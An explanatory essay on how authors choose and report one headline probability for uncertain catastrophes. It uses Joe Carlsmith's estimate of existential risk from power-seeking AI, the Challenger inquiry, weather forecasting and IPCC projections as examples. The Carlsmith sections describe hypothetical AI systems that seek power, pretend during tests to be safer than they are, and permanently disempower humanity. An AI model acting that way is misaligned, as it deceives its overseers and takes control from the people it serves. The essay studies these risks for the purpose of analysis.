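# How to state one probability for an uncertain catastrophe without understating or overstating it

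## What is a headline probability, and why must an author choose one?

A headline probability is the single figure that an author puts first when estimating how likely something is, and that readers later repeat. These figures appear in studies of rare disasters, such as earthquakes, spacecraft failures and abrupt changes in climate, and now also in writing on artificial intelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated a 5% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

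An author usually has several probabilities in mind, because the evidence is thin enough that well-informed people could reach quite different values by reasonable methods. Those values make up the defensible range. But one number has to come first on the page, and a news story or a conversation often includes only one. If the author lists five numbers without ranking them, whoever writes the summary will choose one, and that person probably knows less about what each number means.

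### Probability for an event that has never happened

A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers have crashed. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses this example to explain a reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates a probability. The insurer still has to decide whether "similar" means the same city, age or type of car. Choosing a reference class is far harder for an AI catastrophe, because nothing like it has happened.

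The remaining sense of probability is credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan using the word this way in 1847, and gives a later definition in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 5% in the event regards five cents as the ticket's fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell it for that amount. Nobody has to place the bet, so the definition can apply even to a catastrophe that would leave no one to collect.

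Credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives 10% to a catastrophe and 95% to its absence. They will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, and 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose five cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and many of them conclude that the two credences must add up to 100%. An author who lowers a stated risk from 5% to 1% to be modest is therefore also making a bolder claim about safety, because its stated chance rises from 95% to 99%.

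"The risk is 5%" can also be a claim about how probable the catastrophe is on present evidence, whatever anyone believes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that hypotheses have such evidential probabilities, and that everyone might be certain of something the evidence counts against. Other philosophers doubt that these probabilities exist. Readers often can't tell whether an author is making a claim about the evidence or reporting a personal degree of confidence.

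On either reading, the evidence may not determine a single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that the world will have warmed by over four degrees by 2080. Someone might put it at 0.75 but have no reason to prefer that to 0.7497 or 0.75001. There may be too little evidence to decide, or different pieces of it may favour different hypotheses. Evidence can also be unspecific, as when someone learns only that a coin's chance of landing heads lies between two thirds and one.

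A single probability can hide whether the odds are known, as an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, but a person who had to name one figure might also say one third, since nothing favours blue over yellow. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If they are simply choosing the better chance of winning, no single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red.

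Some philosophers therefore represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions, which they picture as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Defenders of single numbers reply that people lack exact credences only because their brainpower and self-knowledge are limited. Their opponents think that even a perfect reasoner could lack an exact credence if the evidence were poor. The dispute affects how to understand an author's best estimate, meaning the probability the author would give without considering its effect on readers. The author may find this figure by careful reflection, or may partly choose it from figures that the evidence supports equally well.

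### One author, three models, and several kinds of range

Suppose an author has three models of a catastrophe, where a model is any worked-out way of getting from the evidence to a probability. The models might differ on whether safeguards fail one at a time or all together. The author gives 45% weight to a model in which the catastrophe has a 1% probability, 35% to one in which it has 5%, and 20% to one in which it has 30%. These weights are also credences, since they express how much the author trusts each model.

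| What the author writes | Why it is true | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "The model I trust most puts the risk at 1%." | The 1% model has the largest weight. | The danger is remote. |
| "The middle of my three figures is 5%." | One model gives a lower figure and one a higher. | The danger is modest but deserves some precautions. |
| "The risk could be up to 30%." | A model with 20% weight gives that figure. | The danger is close to one in three. |

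The author could also make the risk sound lower or higher by choosing how to report the weights. "I put 80% of my weight on models that give 5% or less" and "I put 55% of my weight on models that give 5% or more" are both true. The headline could also be an average of the models, and there are several ways to calculate one.

If this author reports a range of 1% to 30%, it is a spread between models. People also use "range" for the result of varying the inputs to a single model, and for disagreement between people. The inquiry into the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger disaster contains examples of both. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, describes how a safety officer estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets from nearly 2,900 past flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature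 rockets, excluding the early flights of new designs. With special care over parts and inspection, a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible. These estimates use the same method with different inputs. A range like that measures how sensitive one model is to its inputs, and it may be narrow even though the model is wrong. The author with three models could vary the assumptions behind the 5% model, get 3% to 8%, and publish a "range" that excludes the estimates from both of the other models.

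Disagreement between people at NASA was much wider. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. For the main engines alone, an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 was reasonable, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA management again estimated 1 in 100,000. We can't tell from this spread how unsure any one person was, since each could have been quite confident. A figure also doesn't belong in the defensible range just because somebody holds it. Feynman pointed out that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

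### Shading, error and changes of mind

Shading down means reporting a figure below one's best estimate, usually to avoid alarm or keep one's credibility. Shading up means reporting a figure above it, out of caution, to prompt action, or to offset other people's shading down. The low figure can seem prudent to someone afraid of sounding foolish, and the high one to someone afraid of a disaster.

The author with three models is shading down by giving a 1% headline only if they would give a higher number with no audience in mind. Outsiders can rarely find this out, even with good data, as research on The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, shows. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) tested the channel's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It compared 14 months of forecasts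 for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. Rain should follow 20% of well-calibrated 20% forecasts, but it followed only 5.5% of the channel's same-day 20% forecasts.

Bickel and Kim suggested that this bias was an honest error, though it looks like shading up. The channel's forecasters changed a verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the percentages directly. Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. It seems to have treated all chances below about 30% as roughly the same "dry" forecast, so it did not lower a 20% back towards 5%.

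The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces a different explanation from an article by the statistician Nate Silver. Viewers forgive a forecast of rain that turns into a nice day, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel and the meteorologist who had explained its procedure to Bickel and Kim, said that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage of his book that the economics site Econlib quotes, Silver judges that most commercial forecasters probably bias their forecasts on purpose, unlike the US National Weather Service, whose 20% forecasts do come true 20% of the time. Both explanations of the 5.5% may be partly right. Thousands of forecasts can show that the number was too high, but not what the forecasters believed when they issued it.

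If a catastrophe can happen only once, no series of outcomes can show that a stated 1% should have been 10%.

An author who publishes 5%, reads the critics and then reports 10% because their arguments were good has changed their mind, not shaded the estimate. The same is true if part of the move comes from learning that informed people disagree. The new figure is then a peer-adjusted estimate, a credence that the author has moved towards the views of others, and it is still what the author believes. One rough test for shading is whether the author would give the same figure in private to someone who would neither act on it nor pass it on.

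The test will miss some cases, because a motive can distort a judgement before anyone writes it down. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) describe four experiments in which motives influenced how people reported uncertain information that only they held. They link this to "elasticity", their term for uncertainty and vagueness in the information. A defensible range of 1% to 30% is very elastic, so its author can move towards the convenient end, perhaps without noticing, and still write a defensible number.

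Authors who want to be cautious can give a planning value instead of shading up. A planning value is a deliberately cautious figure for deciding on precautions, labeled to distinguish it from the best estimate. A forecaster might say that the chance of rain is 5%, but that anyone holding a wedding outdoors should plan as if it were 20%. Presenting the 20% without that label would be shading up. Feynman found a related confusion in a NASA document, which stated that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the Shuttle carried people. He could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

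### What honesty could require

At a minimum, authors should say what they believe. Neri Marsili, a philosopher who has surveyed the definitions of lying, notes that insincerity comes in degrees, which depend partly on how confident speakers are that their statement is false. In a paper on lies and partial belief, Marsili concludes that a lie is an assertion that the speaker thinks is more likely false than true. By that standard, the author with three models would lie by asserting that the 1% model is correct, since the author gives that claim only a 45% chance of being true. Saying "My best estimate is 1%" would also be a lie if the author's best estimate were higher, but saying "The model I trust most puts the risk at 1%" would not be.

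A true statement may still mislead, so honesty could also require authors not to create a false impression by choosing which facts to report. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to give a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from passively leaving something out. An author who writes only "up to 30%", expecting readers to remember the 30%, is paltering in a way that exaggerates the risk.

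Choosing which figure to publish can do harm even when nobody wants to hide a danger. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. According to Silver's article, the Service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top them. The Service published the 49-foot figure without its uncertainty because the forecasters feared that the public would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. Curry considers the forecast very good and thinks that any figure so close to the limit should have worried the people in charge of the defences. Still, a 35% chance of a flood would have conveyed the danger better than a crest of 49 feet, which sounds safe behind a 52-foot levee.

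Authors should also let readers check the headline probability. Readers who can see the three models, their inputs and their weights can spot a slanted headline and calculate another with different weights. Nobody could do that with the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000, and Feynman was unsure whether they meant it for "internal or external consumption". An author can be sincere without letting readers check, for example by publishing a 5% they believe but showing no working. An author can also lead with a number they don't believe without deceiving anyone, provided they label it as a planning value and show the working.

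An author who can defend a wide range of probabilities still has to put one figure first. A low figure protects the author's credibility but may leave readers unprepared. A high one may prompt precautions, but it can also frighten people without good reason and make them trust the author less. Because several figures are defensible and no record of outcomes will show which was right, readers cannot easily tell a fair choice from a biased one, and the author may not be able to either.

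## How did a 5% estimate of AI risk raise the problem?

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to write down and test the beliefs behind its spending. Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to reach about 5%. The draft started a public argument about whether people in his field were picking low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith answered that picking high numbers out of caution would also be a mistake.

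### Six premises and their product

The danger in Carlsmith's report is that people could permanently lose control of a capable AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. Such a system may have a reason to seek power even if nobody meant it to, because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as a small group using obedient AI to seize power.

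He meant systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. The table paraphrases his premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
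|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
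| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure was Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He put the second at 80% because planning and an awareness of power seemed useful for many jobs. Most of the remaining 20% covered the chance that collections of specialised tools would do those jobs just as well.

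He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers would choose systems by how well they behave in tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But tests should catch many faults, and the threat of lawsuits, regulation and public anger gives companies a reason to hold back a system they are unsure of.

If developers build systems that are both flawed and tempting to use, Carlsmith expected the less careful ones to use them and their competitors to feel pressure to follow. Smaller accidents might alert the world first, which is partly why he put the fourth premise at 65% and not higher. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humanity losing control of its future, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He admitted he had not thought much about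 the sixth.

### How easily the 5% moves

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and the product is sensitive to modest changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises, and leaving the sixth alone, raises the product to about 12%. Subtracting ten points instead lowers it to about 1.8%. These results differ by a factor of more than six, and it would be hard to defend any of the five figures to within ten points.

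Changing just one premise matters much less. Raising the third premise's probability from 40% to 50% brings the final estimate only to 6.4%. Large changes come from shifting every premise's probability in the same direction, as someone generally hopeful or gloomy about human competence probably would.

Carlsmith ran a test of this kind himself, using low and high figures for all the premises. One version of the footnote reporting the results gives a range of about 1% to 40%, but the version he quoted in the discussion of the draft gives 0.1% to 40%. Like the range of rocket failure rates above, this range comes from varying the inputs to one model. He also tried drawing the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. That narrowed the spread, because the draws are seldom all high or all low, but it also missed some of the ways the premises might be linked.

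Carlsmith also admits in the same footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He could therefore have sincerely published 2% one week and 9% another. Even an honest author who never thinks about readers may have a best estimate that varies tenfold.

Carlsmith also regarded the product as a lower bound, since a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He said he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. His best estimate for power-seeking AI was therefore nearer 6% or 7%, although 5% is the number in the abstract and the one that people repeat. He explained the difference openly and thought it was small compared with the uncertainty in his estimate. Still,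 a headline figure can end up slightly below an author's best estimate just because the multiplication produces a convenient number.

### Bensinger's complaint about low numbers

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, commented on the draft at length. A 5% estimate implies a 95% chance that this particular catastrophe won't happen by 2070, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". The world already looked to him on course for the disaster unless something surprising prevented it. He thought that people wrongly treat a low probability of doom as the modest choice, and that 5% is as bold a prediction as 95%.

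Another commenter rejected the symmetry, arguing that people building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power is a very specific event, and that most events that specific never happen. On this view, the probability starts low and it takes an argument to raise it. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own scenario, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

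Bensinger's second complaint was about motives. He had seen effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, start with a reasonable sense of how serious the danger is, then worry that quoting 25% or 70% would make them look like crackpots. They would then find a way to justify a number between 1% and 10%. This let them say that a disaster was unlikely but would be bad enough to deserve attention, which sounds more moderate than saying it was likely. Bensinger added that he did not know whether any of this applied to Carlsmith, and that it was rude to open a conversation by speculating about someone's motives.

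One of Bensinger's examples from published work was a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky put the probability of it arriving within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness." Bensinger could see the appeal of giving a lower bound, since it is easier to defend and was enough to justify what Open Philanthropy wanted to do. But readers never learned Karnofsky's actual estimate, and they came away with the lowest numbers in his range.

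The second example was a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It put the risk of a severe, possibly existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence over the next hundred years at between 1% and 10%. In September of that year Bensinger wrote, based on private correspondence, that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of future value from unsolved technical problems above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had published a range that excluded the view of most specialists and had not told its readers so. He also argued that if AI is hard to forecast, the range should be wider, and that the difficulty doesn't justify keeping it below 10%.

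He compared this to the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some experts played down their worries. Each author might have a sensible reason for leading with a low figure. But if high figures are always a little more embarrassing to publish than low ones, the public gets a badly skewed idea of what informed people think.

That argument is sound, but Bensinger's examples don't establish that anybody deliberately understated a probability. Karnofsky wrote "at least", which marked his figures as lower bounds, and they were for the arrival of powerful AI, not a catastrophe. The people at 80,000 Hours may have believed their estimate of 1% to 10%. To show that an author had understated a number, Bensinger would have needed a higher figure that the author held privately, and he had none. He did show that publishing only the bottom of a range can leave readers with too low an impression of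 the probability, whatever the author's motive.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agreed with part of the complaint. With numbers this unstable, he wrote, the "conservative" thing is to focus on the higher estimates, and he thought he might revise the text to emphasize them more. But he distinguished deciding what to focus on and how cautious to be, which calls for a planning value, from stating one's best guess. Lowering the best guess to avoid looking strange carries risks, and so does raising it to be on the safe side. He had tried to do neither, "though obviously, it's hard to eliminate biases (in both directions)".

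Bensinger had also argued from hindsight that if the catastrophe really is coming, a long and careful study should not end up 94% confident that it isn't. Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who got 99 of his last hundred predictions wrong. Bob's next prediction may be right, but a sensible person should still give it a low probability beforehand. So a low estimate for a true claim need not reflect bad reasoning. Bensinger had anticipated a similar objection, that someone drawing a ball from an urn with seventeen colours shouldn't expect magenta. He answered that the AI scenario isn't like such a draw, because he would expect it by default. The two men were by then disagreeing about AI, which no rule about how to phrase an estimate could have settled.

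Carlsmith also challenged Bensinger's claim about what researchers believed. He said Bensinger's picture of researchers outside MIRI was in some tension with the evidence he had himself, and he had consulted a number of people who fitted Bensinger's description while writing. The public estimates he could think of were lower. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk at 10% by 2100, a survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% with no date attached, and an older survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. Carlsmith also didn't think AI safety researchers had the same standing on AI risk that climate scientists have on climate, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up the work.

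Another reader offered to bet against Bensinger's claim about the 80%, and the exchange led to a survey. A commenter summed up the result as about 30% among AI safety researchers, which was a little lower than Bensinger had expected, or at least differently spread. By the same commenter's reckoning Carlsmith, Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours and the Oxford survey had all been near 3%. (Karnofsky's number, again, was for something else.)

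The commenter then pointed out that each camp was probably biased toward its own number. People in the 3% camp protect the credibility of their name, their organisation or their field by keeping estimates low. People in the 30% camp chose the work because they were severely worried. Neither observation shows which camp is closer to the truth, since a person with a motive to say 3% may also have good reasons for it. But because of the gap, a reader who knows only one camp will get a poor idea of the disagreement.

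### Do many-step arguments push the answer down?

Bensinger suspected that the method had lowered the number as well. This alleged error is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, made the charge in most detail in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). He traced a well-known case to Nate Silver, the statistician whose writing on weather forecasts appeared above. Silver had split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages, and Trump later won it.

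An author who wants to look reasonably uncertain might give every step a probability near 50%. The overall estimate would then be about 50% with one step, 12.5% with three, and 1.6% with six, so the author could make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for three and six steps, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4.4%. He worried that the report's probabilities had come mostly from its multi-step format.

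Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically sound, but people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. For example, an argument might have two steps, "AI causes huge damage" and "the world fails to stop it from getting worse". Suppose governments are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent, and each step has a 10% chance if they are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent. Each step alone has a 50% chance, so a careless author multiplies them and gets 25%. The correct answer is 41%, because huge damage would be evidence that governments are incompetent, which would raise the chance of the second step to 82%.

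Carlsmith had listed this risk in his report, along with the reluctance to assign very high probabilities to anything. In an appendix he redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a series of ways in which humanity might be fine, and got 95%. He conceded that neither exercise removed the bias, especially as he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

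Soares found the shorter version somewhat better and the positive one no help. In the positive version, humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, so moderate probabilities at each step push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. A fairer check would make survival depend on everything going right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to look uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. These were not Soares's own estimates; he used them to show that the format can bias an estimate just as strongly towards catastrophe.

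Carlsmith found the example helpful but said it works only if humanity needs all three things, and there is surely some chance of surviving without one of them. In his view, an argument has a natural number of steps, and the author should find them without adding more. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them has several separate parts, and anyone who refused to multiply their probabilities would overestimate its likelihood. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needs at least two steps (powerful AI arrives, and everyone dies or loses power because of it), and three seemed close to the minimum. In the discussion of the draft, a reader with forecasting experience added that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

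The estimate could also have been too low because multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith told Bensinger that he did not think such catastrophes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the 5% estimate would imply a total risk of about 10%, still far from Soares's figure.

Judging by Soares's own numbers, most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's 5% seems to have little to do with format. He went through Carlsmith's six premises quickly and gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of about 69%. With the three-premise version he got 77%, and he thought even that was too low. The number of steps changed his answer by eight points, while his disagreement with Carlsmith about AI changed it by more than sixty. But Soares knew about the fallacy and was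 willing to write 95% and 100%. A more hesitant person with his views might have ended up much lower.

The wording of the premises also causes problems. In a later online discussion, one critic accused Carlsmith of the fallacy and recalled the second premise as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build "agentic AI", meaning AI that pursues goals by acting. Another participant agreed about the fallacy but pointed out that the premise is about strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. The critic accepted the correction. They could still disagree about whether "strong" meant a billion dollars a year or much more. Carlsmith had warned that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market.

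### What the other reviewers said

Open Philanthropy collected twelve reviews that gave probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. Seven are below Carlsmith's 5% and five are above it. This spread between reviewers is far wider than the one Carlsmith got by varying his own inputs. As with the NASA estimates, some of these figures may fall outside the defensible range.

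Two reviewers gave the same total, 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance of enormous damage if the first three premises held. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. A breakthrough in AI should therefore alarm Wallace far more than the anonymous reviewer, but a reader couldn't tell that from the totals alone.

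Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated a 30% chance using the six premises and a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI. He thought the report encouraged people to ask whether a particular AI system would take over, when the better question is whether the world will reach a state in which nobody releases a system that could. With many developers, safety requires all of them to behave well for as long as the danger lasts. He compared the task of reaching that state to a board game, where good players work towards strong positions rather than merely trying to avoid losing. Carlsmith agreed that such a stable state mattered, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would require accounting for everything from human misuse of AI to unrelated disasters. Lifland granted that his approach might make the project harder.

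The company Good Judgment later put the questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting questions that usually resolve within a few years. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. The table compares them with Carlsmith's original estimates, Lifland's estimates and Soares's quick ones.

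| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
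| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 69% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | over 77% | 30% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave about a 42% chance that the first three premises would all be true, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They were less worried than he was about what would happen next, because they expected people to notice and contain the problem. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded that question as largely one of ethics, where forecasting skill helps less. Replacing their 40% on that question with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

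The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians. The multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the steps makes the answer too low, could explain the gap. The gap doesn't prove it, though, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not equal the median of everyone's totals. Good Judgment had asked the forecasters whether their products differed from the number they would have given without the steps, so they were at least aware of the problem.

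The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that human-level AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), if it arrives by 2070, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half of what they had given for Carlsmith's advanced systems. The two estimates can be consistent because he defines those systems differently from AGI, though he wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap.

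Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and their record on long-range questions is less proven. He had also already allowed for the many thoughtful people who think the risk is lower than he does. But he accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him less confident, since higher numbers would have made him more confident.

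### Where his estimate went afterwards

By then the 5% was out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith had added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't update the percentages for the six premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about. The fifth may be one, since he had written in his replies to Soares that he was thinking of revising it. His reason was that a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be more likely to lose control altogether than he had allowed. Raising the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the product of the six to just over 10%.

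He had changed his mind, and nothing suggests that he secretly believed 10% in 2021. But the new figure, "more than 10%", has the form that Bensinger had criticised in Karnofsky's. It gives only a minimum, so it could describe a belief of 11% or of 60%.

In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic, a company that builds frontier AI systems, to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith* gives this as his current work. In the announcement, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. He included Anthropic among the companies that might cause this, and he thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

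Moving to Anthropic changed the pressures on Carlsmith when he estimates the risk. He arranged to write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself, with the company approving only what he publishes about his work there. He acknowledged that colleagues and social pressure might still influence what he says. He also decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, and recognised that they could distort his judgement. An employee with shares has a financial reason to make the risk sound small. But a commenter on his announcement observed that outsiders often assume AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Some readers could therefore take a high estimate from him as advertising rather than an honest warning.

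The 2025 statement has no end date and covers more than power-seeking AI, whereas the 2021 and 2022 figures were for risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so it is compatible with his 2022 figure but does not show whether his estimate has risen since.

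## Have climate scientists understated or overstated the danger?

Nobody can yet check Carlsmith's estimate against an outcome. Climate scientists have faced the same two accusations for longer, and some of their predictions are old enough to compare with what happened. People who doubt the danger accuse them of exaggerating it to win attention and research money. Other critics, including some climate scientists, say the profession plays it down. Both sides can point to real errors, though mostly in predictions of different quantities.

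Much of the argument is about the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors have to agree on a common text, and many people treat the figures in that text as the view of the whole field.

### Predictions that proved too low

In 2007 the climate modeller James Hansen published a paper on what he called "scientific reticence", which he thought was stopping researchers from telling the public how dangerous a break-up of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would be. He said scientists feel pressure to be conservative, respond to new evidence only gradually, and write papers "larded with caveats". He later added that their fear of raising a false alarm is more immediate than their fear of doing too little about a real danger.

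Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, developed this into a general hypothesis that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They named this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They thought scientists were especially anxious to avoid predicting too much, since an ordinary fear of being wrong would apply equally to predicting too little.

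Their evidence came from earlier studies that had compared IPCC projections with measurements. The clearest miss was in sea level. The IPCC's third report, from 2001, projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any of the models behind the fourth report, from 2007. The temperature projections were more accurate. The world warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the IPCC's range.

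One of these studies, by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., found that the central projections of temperature and sea level in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had been too high. Brysse and colleagues reported this finding but based their case on the three later reports, where they found either no bias or underestimation. They also noted that the IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

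Their most detailed example is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Before the 2007 report, observers saw parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. The report's total included the contributions that could be calculated reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers. It also included a small allowance for ice continuing to flow into the sea at about the same rate, but nothing for the flow speeding up. The report could instead have used the models with warnings, given several rough estimates, or presented its total as a probable minimum.

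The result was a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Critics complained that the IPCC's range, even with its caveats, made the likely rise look too small. Several IPCC authors told interviewers they had made the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues thought it equally plausible that these authors had been too cautious, but admitted it was too early to know whether the range was too low.

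They blame the norms of objectivity, restraint, moderation and scepticism, which scientists usually regard as virtues. A dramatic result provokes emotion, and most scientists feel that emotion has no place in their work. Scientists also depend on the respect of colleagues, who may distrust anyone who seems carried away. Conventional statistics also leans towards understatement, because its high bar for declaring an effect real makes it easier to miss one that exists.

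Attacks from outside also push scientists toward understatement. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds needed for the chemical reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman then said that the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

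None of this shows that IPCC authors published figures they didn't believe. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the team's 2009 interview with Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in its report. That would be shading down in the strict sense, but it is only his impression, and he gave no figures.

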